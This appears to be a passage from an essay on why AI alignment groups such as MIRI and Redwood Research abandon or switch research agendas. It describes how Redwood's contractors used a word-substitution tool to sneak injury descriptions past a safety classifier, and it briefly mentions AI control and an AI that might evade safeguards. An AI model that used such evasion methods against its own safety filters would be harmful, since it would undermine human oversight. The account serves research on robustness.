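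That influence makes later moves harder to interpret. Suppose ten researchers a year leave reverse-engineering because their own projects failed, and the announcement persuades another 20 who had no such results. An observer who treats all 30 departures as separate failures will count three times as many failures as there were. The 20 may still have moved for good reasons, because the announcement contained arguments as well as an invitation. Daniel Tan's departure is easier to interpret. Tan welcomed the announcement but had left mechanistic interpretability 11 months earlier, so the announcement can't have been the cause.

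The team also said in its announcement which beliefs its argument depended on, which helps an investigator judge why other researchers switched. A researcher who shares those beliefs and switched in early 2026 may have found the argument convincing. One who expects AGI in thirty years and cares most about how networks think would have to give some other reason for switching.

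## MIRI and Redwood Research: stopping projects that had disappointed

Google DeepMind's team published much of the evidence behind its changes of direction. Two American nonprofits, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Redwood Research, have also said publicly that their work fell short, but outsiders have found their decisions harder to check. MIRI had kept most of that work private. Redwood published its results and only later decided that it had described them too favourably.

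### MIRI's 2017 programme

MIRI had already changed course several times. Its founders set it up in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that a more intelligent AI would be more moral. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, concluded that the assumption was wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to what people now call alignment. Later accounts can omit such changes. MIRI (2025), a summary of its history for donors, describes its main focus from 2000 to about 2022 as technical research on avoiding catastrophe, which leaves out the original aim of its first three years.

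In 2017, MIRI began the research programme that later failed. Most modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a huge set of numbers to reduce the system's errors, and nobody designs the reasoning that results. MIRI wanted a practical foundation for building AI without gradient descent, so that people could follow the AI's reasoning. Its researchers kept the work private by default, so outsiders never learned much about what they tried.

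In December 2019 MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later, executive director Nate Soares wrote in a statement from MIRI (2020) that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work, and he did not cite a failed test.

Soares didn't know whether to blame the theory, MIRI's execution or the difficulty of the subject. He and many colleagues still had some hope for the theory, and thought someone might rescue the projects by finding mistakes in MIRI's approach. Slow progress was one reason to stop. Soares believed the field was working to a deadline, the arrival of artificial general intelligence, and that work too slow to meet it should give way to something with a real chance. Slow progress toward a deadline can be a good reason to leave even a sound theory.

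Soares had no better agenda to move to, however, and MIRI's leaders remained pessimistic about most of the alternatives. Under the expected-value rule, leaving a programme to search for a better one can still be worthwhile. If the current programme is worth 5, and a year's search has a one-in-five chance of finding an agenda worth 50, the search has an expected value of 10, twice that of staying. But Soares gave no such estimates, so readers can't tell how close the decision was.

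Fashion is a poor explanation for the decision, because MIRI expected its next directions to differ from those popular elsewhere. MIRI also wasn't short of money. It had received about $6.4 million that year, and it postponed its usual winter fundraiser until it had firmer plans to show donors. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the 2017 work, and others explored new ideas.

The pandemic may have played a part too. Many of MIRI's researchers spent 2020 living and working together in quiet rural places. MIRI credited this arrangement with quicker feedback and more changes of direction, of which leaving the 2017 programme was the biggest. Living together may have helped the researchers face bad news sooner, but they may also have lost hope partly because their colleagues did.

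### From research to policy

MIRI spent the next two years looking for better plans. In 2023 it changed strategy again, and in January 2024 it announced that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. Its main objective was now an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

Harlan Stewart, who had recently joined MIRI to run its newsletter, said MIRI made the change because it had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to stop.

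On the first point, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they expected. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate was that artificial general intelligence was nine years away. On the second, an article by Yudkowsky was the most viewed page on *Time*'s website for a week. At a US Senate forum that December, the majority leader opened by asking the guests, including MIRI's new chief executive, how likely they thought doomsday was.

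The second ground is evidence about the plan itself, even though it sounds like fashion because it concerns what other people think. A plan to persuade governments depends on whether the public and politicians will listen. MIRI would have been responding to a social signal if it had moved because other safety organisations were taking up policy work. A week of web traffic and a polite hearing were still only modest evidence that governments would agree to a treaty. MIRI acknowledged this, saying its policy efforts were very unlikely to succeed but more likely to than any other plan it knew of.

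A staff member dissented in a note to the announcement, arguing that research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term, and that technical arguments aimed at regulators and AI companies would achieve more than philosophical ones aimed at the public. Readers mostly welcomed the change, but one predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and put people off technical research.

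MIRI has kept to its new strategy. At the end of 2025 it had about seven people in communications, a governance team that had drafted an international agreement, and only a small amount of in-house alignment research. Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had been a bestseller that autumn. MIRI had hoped to raise $6 million but received $3.4 million, including a matching grant. In November 2026 the recent items on its updates page all concerned policy or communication, including a news service about AI and a memo on China's interest in international rules.

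MIRI noted that by then, heads of AI companies and more than a thousand employees had called for a possible slowdown. Those calls came too late to count in favour of the 2023 decision.

### Redwood's filter for injuries

Buck Shlegeris worked on MIRI's 2017 programme before helping to start Redwood in 2021. Redwood's first project concerned AI systems that might do great harm by failing even once. It used adversarial training, which means searching for inputs that make a system fail, adding them to its training data and repeating the process.

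Redwood's team needed a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe and chose injuries in fan fiction. A language model read three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth. A classifier rejected any sentence that seemed to describe someone being injured, and the model tried again until one passed. In September 2021 Redwood said its first goal was a classifier so good that nobody could find a prompt with a noticeable chance of getting an injury past it. Redwood wasn't sure how many decimal places of reliability to aim for.

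For *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), contractors wrote 1,492 examples meant to fool the classifier, and GPT-3 paraphrased these into 12,514 more. Contractors then produced another 4,904 with a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements that would make the classifier less likely to flag the text. In an informal trial, one contractor found a successful example every 20 minutes with the tool and one in three and a half hours without it.

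| Measure | Before adversarial training | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed, out of 2,447 in ordinary stories | 2 | 2 |
| Estimated failure rate of the whole system | 0.003% | 0.002% |
| Contractors' time to find a failure, using the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

With the classifier as a filter, the share of the model's sentences that contained an injury fell from about 2.4% to 0.002%. But the classifier had done almost as well before any adversarial training, because the team had set it to reject anything remotely suspicious, and the error bars were too wide to tell the rates before and after training apart. Like Nadia's test on short articles, the test on ordinary stories was too easy to show whether the method helped. The contractors' attacks were a better test, and they showed a twofold improvement. One reader of Redwood's announcement, who had hoped for an improvement of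 many orders of magnitude, asked whether the project had actually worked.

### The correction and the end of the project

That September, in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Daniel Ziegler (writing as dmz, 2022) answered that Redwood had fallen well short of its target and regretted giving a misleading impression. After the paper came out, a colleague had spent about 40 minutes with the tool and written a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.1%.

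Ziegler didn't think the project had shown that adversarial training fails, because the team's own choices could explain the result. Contractors had mostly found borderline cases, such as a hint that someone had died the day before, so the classifier never trained on blatant ones. The team had retrained it only once while contractors were using the tool, so the contractors could repeat the same tricks. Ziegler also suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of the attacks. And a small model could miss an injury because it didn't understand the story, which is weak evidence about how a capable system might understand and misbehave anyway.

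Redwood then tried simpler tasks that a computer could check automatically. It stopped after several months with less progress than the team wanted. An academic who advised on this stage thought one or two months should have been enough to decide. Some of the delay arose because the team didn't know the earlier research well, and it once spent weeks stuck on a version of a problem that specialists already knew.

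In the spring of 2023 a group of outside critics called the failure "wholly unsurprising". Machine-learning researchers had spent nearly a decade looking for defences against such attacks. On a standard image test, even models with the best defence classified fewer than half of the pictures correctly after barely visible changes, and Redwood had attempted the harder task of resisting attackers who could write anything they liked. The critics thought Redwood would have saved time and money by reading the literature properly or talking to specialists. They also credited Redwood for being willing to drop an agenda, having seen other groups stick with poor ones permanently.

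The academic adviser replied that anyone can tell such a story about an ambitious project once it has failed. People had also predicted failure for many of his own successful projects. He thought Redwood had chosen a good problem but pursued it badly, partly by taking on both unrestricted attackers and a definition of failure that only people could apply, each of which was hard. The critics answered that they did not object to the choice of problem, but that a team entering a well-studied area needs a new idea.

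Most of the failed defences that critics pointed to were on record before Redwood began, so their warning was more than hindsight. But that record showed only that success was unlikely, and an unlikely success can be worth a small attempt. The better complaint is that this attempt took so much staff time, and Shlegeris came to agree. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, he and Greenblatt recall that the whole technical staff worked on the project for its first six months. Shlegeris now wishes they had begun with a one-month project whose failure would have mattered little.

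He also says the first account was rosy because Redwood was competing with Anthropic for recruits and felt pressure to look strong. Social pressure like this can distort how a team reports its results and mislead the team as well as its readers. In late 2021 Redwood's leaders thought the project had gone pretty well, so they split the organisation between more adversarial training and interpretability. The move into interpretability therefore can't have been a response to the disappointing results, although someone looking only at the order of Redwood's publications might assume it was. Redwood has since moved again, to safeguards meant to work even if an AI system is trying to get round them.

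Anthropic later used a broadly similar approach to build classifiers that screen a chatbot's conversations for dangerous material. Shlegeris and Greenblatt say Redwood's paper had little influence on that work, and Greenblatt thinks Redwood might have managed some version of it in 2022 or 2023. Anthropic's success makes it more likely that Redwood's problems came from its task and execution, but it doesn't show that adversarial training can reach the near-perfect reliability Redwood wanted.

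### The eight questions applied to both

| Question | MIRI's 2017 programme | Redwood's adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting result | None named | The paper's results, then slow follow-up work |
| Strength of the result | Unknown outside MIRI | Strong against this classifier, weak against the method |
| Stopping condition | None published | A published goal without a number or a date |
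| Moving alone | Probably, since it rejected popular directions | Unclear |
| Standard and goal | Same goal, no new agenda yet | Same goal, easier tasks |
| Fall in effort | Partial, with some staff attempting a rescue | In stages over more than a year |
| Reason to return | Finding a mistake it could correct | A better-chosen task and better execution |
| Standing and money | Admitted failure and delayed a fundraiser | Admitted overstating its results |

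Both organisations risked their reputations by admitting failure, so it is hard to believe they stopped to look good. Redwood's admission was less spontaneous than MIRI's because it followed complaints, including one from Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Redwood's main funder. Still, Redwood published enough detail, including the 26 minutes and the exploding eyes, for a reader to disagree and decide that the method deserved another year.

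Nobody can do that with MIRI's programme. Outsiders know that two well-informed people lost hope, and have to decide how far to trust their judgment. People can also lose hope for reasons unrelated to the research, such as exhaustion or a belief that dangerous AI will arrive sooner than they had thought. MIRI could have kept its methods secret and still published a stopping condition in 2017, for example that it would stop unless the work had produced a certain kind of working software by the end of 2020. Readers would then at least have known whether the programme had failed a test its leaders once thought fair.

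### A new method or a new route

Redwood and, in 2020, MIRI changed their methods but continued doing technical safety research. MIRI made a larger change in 2023. It still wanted humanity to survive the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, but it now hoped to achieve this mainly by having governments stop the technology, with technical research in a minor role.

A method's failure can justify dropping that method, but it is weak evidence about the methods other people are using. To give up on technical research as the main route, MIRI needed reasons to think that nobody's method would be ready in time. The failure of its own private research could provide only a small part of those reasons. The rest came from its forecasts and from its low opinion of other alignment proposals, which it already held in 2020. A researcher who expects more time, or who thinks better of those proposals, should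 lower her confidence in technical alignment only slightly on hearing that MIRI has left it.

MIRI's policy work also depends partly on the alignment research it moved away from. As an invented example, suppose alignment research has a 30% chance of success if it gets 20 years and almost none if it gets less, and the chance of getting 20 years is 20%. Research then succeeds about 6% of the time. A campaign that raises the chance of getting 20 years to 30% increases the chance of success to about 9%, but only if other people keep doing the research. On these numbers, MIRI could reasonably move most of its staff to policy, but it would be a mistake for the whole field to follow. Soares and Yudkowsky would dispute the example, because they would rather use the extra time to make people more intelligent and leave alignment to those people.

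## The field's turn to language models

In its 2017 programme, MIRI looked for a way to build AI without gradient descent, but by then much of alignment research was turning towards systems trained with it. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo (2026) dates the start of this shift to around OpenAI's founding. Earlier work had focused on the mathematical theory of agent foundations. In 2015, for example, Nate Soares described MIRI as asking what people would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler". Ten years later, most alignment researchers were running experiments on neural networks, especially language models.

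Many of the alignment researchers who worked on language models had never changed agenda, since most of the field's growth came from newcomers. But some had, including Paul Christiano, who wrote several papers on agent foundations before he made the best-known case for studying deep learning.

Nearly everything on record about why researchers turned to language models comes from people describing their own choices or those of friends, employers and rivals, often years later. Ngo, for example, worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, and now favours theory.

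### Christiano's case for studying existing methods

In November 2016 Christiano argued that developers might build "prosaic" AGI, meaning AGI made by scaling up known methods, without any new insight into how intelligence works. He put the chance of this above 10%. He thought that if prosaic AGI was possible at all, there was a significant chance of broadly human-level AI within 10 to 20 years.

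A 10% chance of prosaic AGI could still justify making it the field's largest focus, as he recommended, if alignment work is worth much more when powerful AI arrives soon. He guessed that an hour of the work was worth perhaps ten times as much if powerful AI arrived within 15 years as if it arrived later. If we assume, for simplicity, that prosaic AGI would arrive within that time and any other kind after it, the prosaic case has a weight of 0.1 × 10 = 1 and the other case has a weight of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Slightly more than half the value of alignment work would then come from the prosaic case, even though it is less likely.

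Christiano thought this work could start immediately. Nobody knew which network design would win, but he calculated that knowing in advance would speed up the work by at most one divided by the probability of the most likely design. If that probability was one in four, researchers who worked on that design would progress at most four times more slowly than if they had known the winner.

Some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought nobody could align such a system. Christiano replied that it is very hard to be confident that a problem has no solution, because the claim has to cover every possible approach. If the problem was insoluble, a convincing demonstration of that would also be valuable, because it would show that people had to agree not to build such systems.

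This is unusually good evidence of a reasoned change of direction, because Christiano gave a date, a probability and an account of what he would learn if he was wrong, all before anyone had built a GPT model. But his argument is about which systems to study and has little about how to study them, so it doesn't explain why so many people took up experiments. Researchers could also have followed it by developing a mathematical theory of neural networks, and Christiano himself later left OpenAI to do theoretical work at the Alignment Research Center.

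### Scaling, and something to experiment on

The field turned to language models partly because they became good enough to be worth testing, which few people had expected. Ngo recalls Jan Leike telling DeepMind's safety team in 2019 that AGI might be about six years away, and thinks almost nobody there agreed except Shane Legg, one of the company's founders. DeepMind's senior scientists expected AGI to need a body, even if only a virtual one, so the few people working on language were mostly training characters in game-like worlds to follow instructions. A researcher who bet on language models in 2019 was therefore not following the wider fashion in AI, though she may have been following a small circle of colleagues.

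Researchers disagree about how quickly opinion changed. One remembers academics hardly noticing OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, which showed that language models improve predictably with size, data and computing power. Ngo says the same paper did a lot to alert academics to the possibility of AGI. They may be thinking of different years or different academics, but an investigator who spoke to only one of them could misdate the change.

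Christiano's main prediction has held up well. Ngo accepts that events have vindicated the idea of prosaic AGI, because AI has come much closer to AGI without any fundamental discovery about intelligence. His agreement is stronger evidence than a supporter's would be, because he thinks the field went badly wrong. He adds that some early believers in scaling, including Leike and Dario Amodei, were too optimistic about timing and had expected AGI by now.

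Capable models also gave researchers something to test. Anthropic wrote in its first paper that earlier researchers had an excuse for not tackling alignment directly, because "general purpose, highly capable AIs were not available for investigation". The arrival of such models was a change in circumstances that can justify a pivot, regardless of how popular the pivot is.

But alignment researchers had helped to bring the change about. According to Ngo, Amodei justified OpenAI's larger language models partly by saying that people needed a model they could talk to about human values. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on alignment there, later recalled that when the models struggled to follow instructions, the team decided to make them stronger. Anthropic likewise built an assistant so that it would have one to align. A student who entered the field in 2023 could take capable language models as given,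 but the people who built them can justify building them only with the arguments they had beforehand.

### Whether newcomers should follow the successful paradigm

A few years before Ngo's essay, a doctoral student argued online that deep learning's success had unduly influenced alignment researchers, and pointed out that AI had seen earlier enthusiasms, such as expert systems in the 1980s. At a debate during a large AI conference in 2019, most of the audience voted against keeping the field's focus mainly on machine learning, although most of the conference's papers were about it. Someone suggested, to laughter, that people worked on machine learning because it got them published.

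A safety researcher asked in reply why the influence was undue, arguing that someone who knows little about the alternatives should pay most attention to the most successful paradigm. The researcher agreed that AI as a whole should explore other approaches, but thought alignment had too few people to cover them all. In the researcher's view, alignment researchers should study the dominant paradigm and be ready to switch when a new one appeared.

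This reply is stronger for alignment than for most sciences, because the popularity of a method among AI developers helps determine which systems will exist and need aligning. A theory's popularity among physicists doesn't change how particles behave. For an alignment researcher, the developers' choice is therefore evidence about the problem as well as a social signal. Following an agenda because it is popular among other alignment researchers can't be justified in this way. Thousands of engineers are building language models, which is a reason to study those models, but not to use whichever technique is in favour that year.

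In a 2026 online discussion, one participant argued that theoretical alignment was in a slump because it was hard to see where it fitted in. People had assumed that building AGI would require a deep understanding of intelligence, and that this understanding would also show them how to steer AGI. Developers had instead succeeded by trial and error, so the participant concluded that alignment would have to proceed the same way, by asking narrow questions about current models.

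Christiano answered that many theorists had long expected language models to reach AGI, and quoted his own argument from ten years earlier. The Alignment Research Center's methods were meant to apply to these models. Others objected that trial and error works only if people survive their errors, which they might not with an AI much more capable than themselves. These are good replies. The way developers built AI is evidence against theories that were supposed to guide its construction, but much weaker evidence against theories that might explain or control what they have built.

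### How a field can drift without anyone following a crowd

John Wentworth's December 2024 essay *The Field of AI Alignment* compares the field to a man looking for his keys under a streetlight. His main explanation for this doesn't require anyone to care about prestige. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate and gets small but tangible results, so he feels he is making progress, and funders continue to support him.

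If many people decide this way, the whole field can change. Suppose 50 newcomers start on a hard problem and 50 on an easy one, and that each year 30% of those on the hard problem and 80% of those on the easy one get enough results to continue. After two years, four or five people are left on the hard problem and 32 on the easy one. Alice's departure was evidence-driven and Bob had good results to justify staying, but the field has still moved towards what is easy, whether or not it is important.

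Wentworth also describes people who avoid a problem before they have properly examined it. His third character, Carol, briefly sees the central difficulty in Alice's problem, has no idea how to begin, and turns back to something easier. She then finds a reason for doing so, or doesn't need one because her friends treat the easier work as useful. Companies may choose between safety views in a similar way. A chief executive who wants to build AGI first and hears two safety thinkers disagree will tend to adopt the view that seems more compatible with racing.

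The selection model is plausible, but it predicts the same drift whether the easy problems are useless or the right ones to solve. Wentworth acknowledges this. He assumes that most of the field is looking in the wrong place and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. One reviewer of the essay thought much of what Wentworth called streetlighting was sensible prioritisation by tractability, and accused him of complaining that other researchers' taste differed from his own. Another reviewer found his account of flinching insightful, but thought people could do excellent work by following their curiosity without aiming directly at the central problem.

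People can also waste years by refusing to leave a hard problem. One commenter suggested this had done as much harm in alignment as streetlighting, since many of the agendas that leading researchers were pursuing in 2018 had made little progress. Another compared Wentworth with the language experts who had dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern-matching that avoided the real problem of understanding. Scaling up a text predictor had looked like streetlighting, but it turned out to be the way forward. This shows that experts can be wrong about which problems are central, though not that today's experiments will turn out as well.

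### Arguments that can justify almost any job

Ngo gives social motives a much larger role. In his account, researchers increasingly justified their work by saying it would advance alignment more than it advanced AI's capabilities. Testing such a claim requires a comparison with a world in which the work never happened. Nobody can observe that world, so people can imagine whichever version favours the job they want. Ngo thinks many wanted to feel they were influencing events, and that the most influential jobs tend to bring "money and prestige and proximity to power".

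Ngo's main example is the argument from overhang. If computing hardware accumulates while algorithms lag behind, a later breakthrough could use all of it at once and cause a dangerous jump. Some people concluded that faster progress now would be safer. Ngo objects that they used this reasoning to defend speeding up one ingredient of AI after another, each time assuming that some other ingredient would limit the pace. He heard Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, make the argument, and later learned that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for chip factories, which would produce more of the hardware whose accumulation was supposedly dangerous.

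A commenter replied that Ngo had misstated the argument. Its defenders accept that acceleration brings powerful AI sooner, but they think progress will then be slower at each level of ability, because less hardware will exist, and that this will leave more months to study nearly dangerous systems. The argument may be right in this form, but a careful reader had to spell that form out, which supports Ngo's complaint that people could use the argument loosely.

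Ngo's other example is WebGPT, a language model that could look things up on the web. A senior OpenAI researcher presented it as alignment work, arguing roughly that a model that can check facts will be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project, which became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. A colleague who did not work on it recalls telling everyone involved that the honesty argument was bad. If that memory is accurate, people could have seen the argument's weakness at the time.

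### How far the testimony can be trusted

Ngo is most credible when he writes about himself. He says that closeness to power was a large part of why he joined OpenAI. He also discovered that he had once voted strongly against a post about the community's reluctance to criticise AI companies, and thinks he did so because he feared alienating OpenAI. The vote was recorded at the time, and he had no obvious reason to invent such an unflattering explanation for it.

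Ngo is less reliable about other people's motives. In his essay, he originally cited Amodei as unwilling to hold back even the scaling-laws paper. Readers replied that OpenAI had withheld it for about six months, and one had heard that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo withdrew the claim, explaining that he had inferred Amodei's attitude from Amodei's role as leader of the team. He deserves credit for the correction, but his mistake shows how easily someone who already suspects a motive can read it into an outcome.

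Another of Ngo's inferences is open to doubt. Some researchers had argued that language models were a safer route to AGI than reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Alignment researchers at all three leading companies then added reinforcement learning to their language models, and Ngo treats this as significant evidence that the argument was insincere. But someone could sincerely think it safer to train a model on human text and then adjust it with rewards than to rely on rewards from the start.

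Christiano's career poses a problem for Ngo's account. A commenter pointed out that Christiano and Jacob Hilton, who had worked on WebGPT, left OpenAI for a small theory group, which would be surprising if prestige had largely determined their choices. Ngo answered that the benefits of working at such a company diminish after a few years, so their leaving did not count much against his model. That may be right, but if his model fits both joining and leaving, neither choice is much evidence for it.

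Jan Kulveit, who works on the alignment of complex systems in Prague, described the incentives facing a group that did not switch. In early 2023 his group discussed ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them room to write down intermediate steps, but it published none of this and continued with theory. It then had trouble keeping staff and raising money, though its funding has since improved. Kulveit argues that people get almost no credit for steps they don't take. He doubts that most people will go on giving up money and standing, and expects their beliefs to shift until the rewarded choice seems right.

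Sam Marks, who now leads a team at Anthropic working on how people can supervise more capable AI, made the opposite charge. He argued that good science tries simple methods first, and that visible progress on practical tasks helps expose false insights. In his view, Ngo left himself open to "intellectual fads" by trusting his own sense of which theories are deep. Marks has an interest in defending work like his own, but fashion can spread through a small group of theorists as easily as through a company, and theorists have fewer results that could show them they are wrong.

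Another commenter thought honest disagreement explained more than motivated reasoning did. Someone who expects AI systems to do most of the alignment research will worry less about making them capable, and would choose the jobs Ngo distrusts even if those jobs paid badly. After one critic showed that Eliezer Yudkowsky had praised some of the early work on training language models with human feedback, Ngo said he was somewhat more inclined to see that work as "a reasonable bet at the time".

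### Three separate claims

People in this debate conflate three claims: that the paradigm changed, that individuals moved for social reasons, and that the resulting allocation of researchers is bad. Three hypothetical fields, each with 100 people, show how any one of these claims can be true without the other two.

| What happens | Paradigm changed | Social motives | Bad allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
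| A new kind of AI appears, 60 people move because of it, and the field needed about 60 there | Yes | No | No |
| Nothing new appears, 20 people take better-paid experimental jobs, and the field had too few experimenters | No | Yes | No |
| Nothing new appears, people like Alice leave a hard problem one by one, and nobody is left on it | No | No | Yes |

Evidence for one claim about the turn to language models doesn't establish another. The models' success doesn't show that people moved to them for that reason, since many may have moved for the salaries. Ngo's admission about OpenAI doesn't show that it was the wrong place for alignment researchers. A shortage of people in theory wouldn't show that anyone left it for a bad reason.

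The evidence for a changed paradigm is by far the strongest, because both sides accept it. Some people say social motives affected them, but nobody has measured how many. The allocation of research effort is the hardest to judge because it depends on how future AI will work. *Foom & Doom 2* argues that today's language models behave well largely because they learn by imitating people, and predicts that future AI will depend on reinforcement learning and treat people as a resource to exploit. If that is right, much of what researchers have learned from language models may not apply to future AI, even if they had good reasons for studying them.

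People can also accept the new paradigm and still think the field divides its effort poorly. Christiano wrote in 2026 that incremental work on current models was valuable, but that machine-learning researchers and others were underrating more fundamental work. Ngo now hopes that a deeper theory of intelligence will help align ordinary neural networks, a possibility he thinks Christiano's original argument overlooked.

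### Records that would help

Predictions with known dates would be the most useful evidence about why individual researchers moved to language models. Some theorists doubted that scaling would produce powerful AI, and the success of GPT-3 gave them a reason to reconsider. Others expected scaling to work but thought nobody could align the result, and GPT-3's success gave them little reason to change their minds. If evidence drove the turn, the first group should have moved sooner and in greater numbers. If both groups moved together after ChatGPT brought in money and attention, social pull would be the more likely explanation. Some of the relevant documents are private, including one Amodei wrote around 2018 to argue for scaling.

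Funding data could show whether grants for experiments came before or after researchers turned to them, but the data would need to include rejected applications. If independent judges rated old theoretical and experimental proposals equally highly, but funders had accepted far more of the experimental ones, that would be evidence of the selection Wentworth describes. Job offers matter too, especially declined ones. One participant in the discussion of Ngo's essay estimated that working on capabilities would pay ten times as much.

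The people who stayed with theory saw the same results as those who left, so an interviewer could ask how they interpreted those results. If they accept that scaling worked but doubt that lessons from current models will carry over, the two groups disagree about extrapolation, and neither is necessarily following fashion. If many say the results persuaded them but they didn't want to join a company, or that they wanted to move but couldn't get an offer, then jobs and circumstances had more influence on who switched than views of the evidence did. An investigator would also need to find people like Alice, who left alignment research altogether, because surveys of current researchers miss them.

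Ngo proposes that people publish the beliefs their future decisions depend on, and say so when those beliefs prove false or they change their minds. He has begun by publishing his own belief that research is reliably valuable if it aims at deep scientific understanding and the people doing it have integrity. That is too vague to work as a stopping condition, but readers can at least compare it with what he does next.
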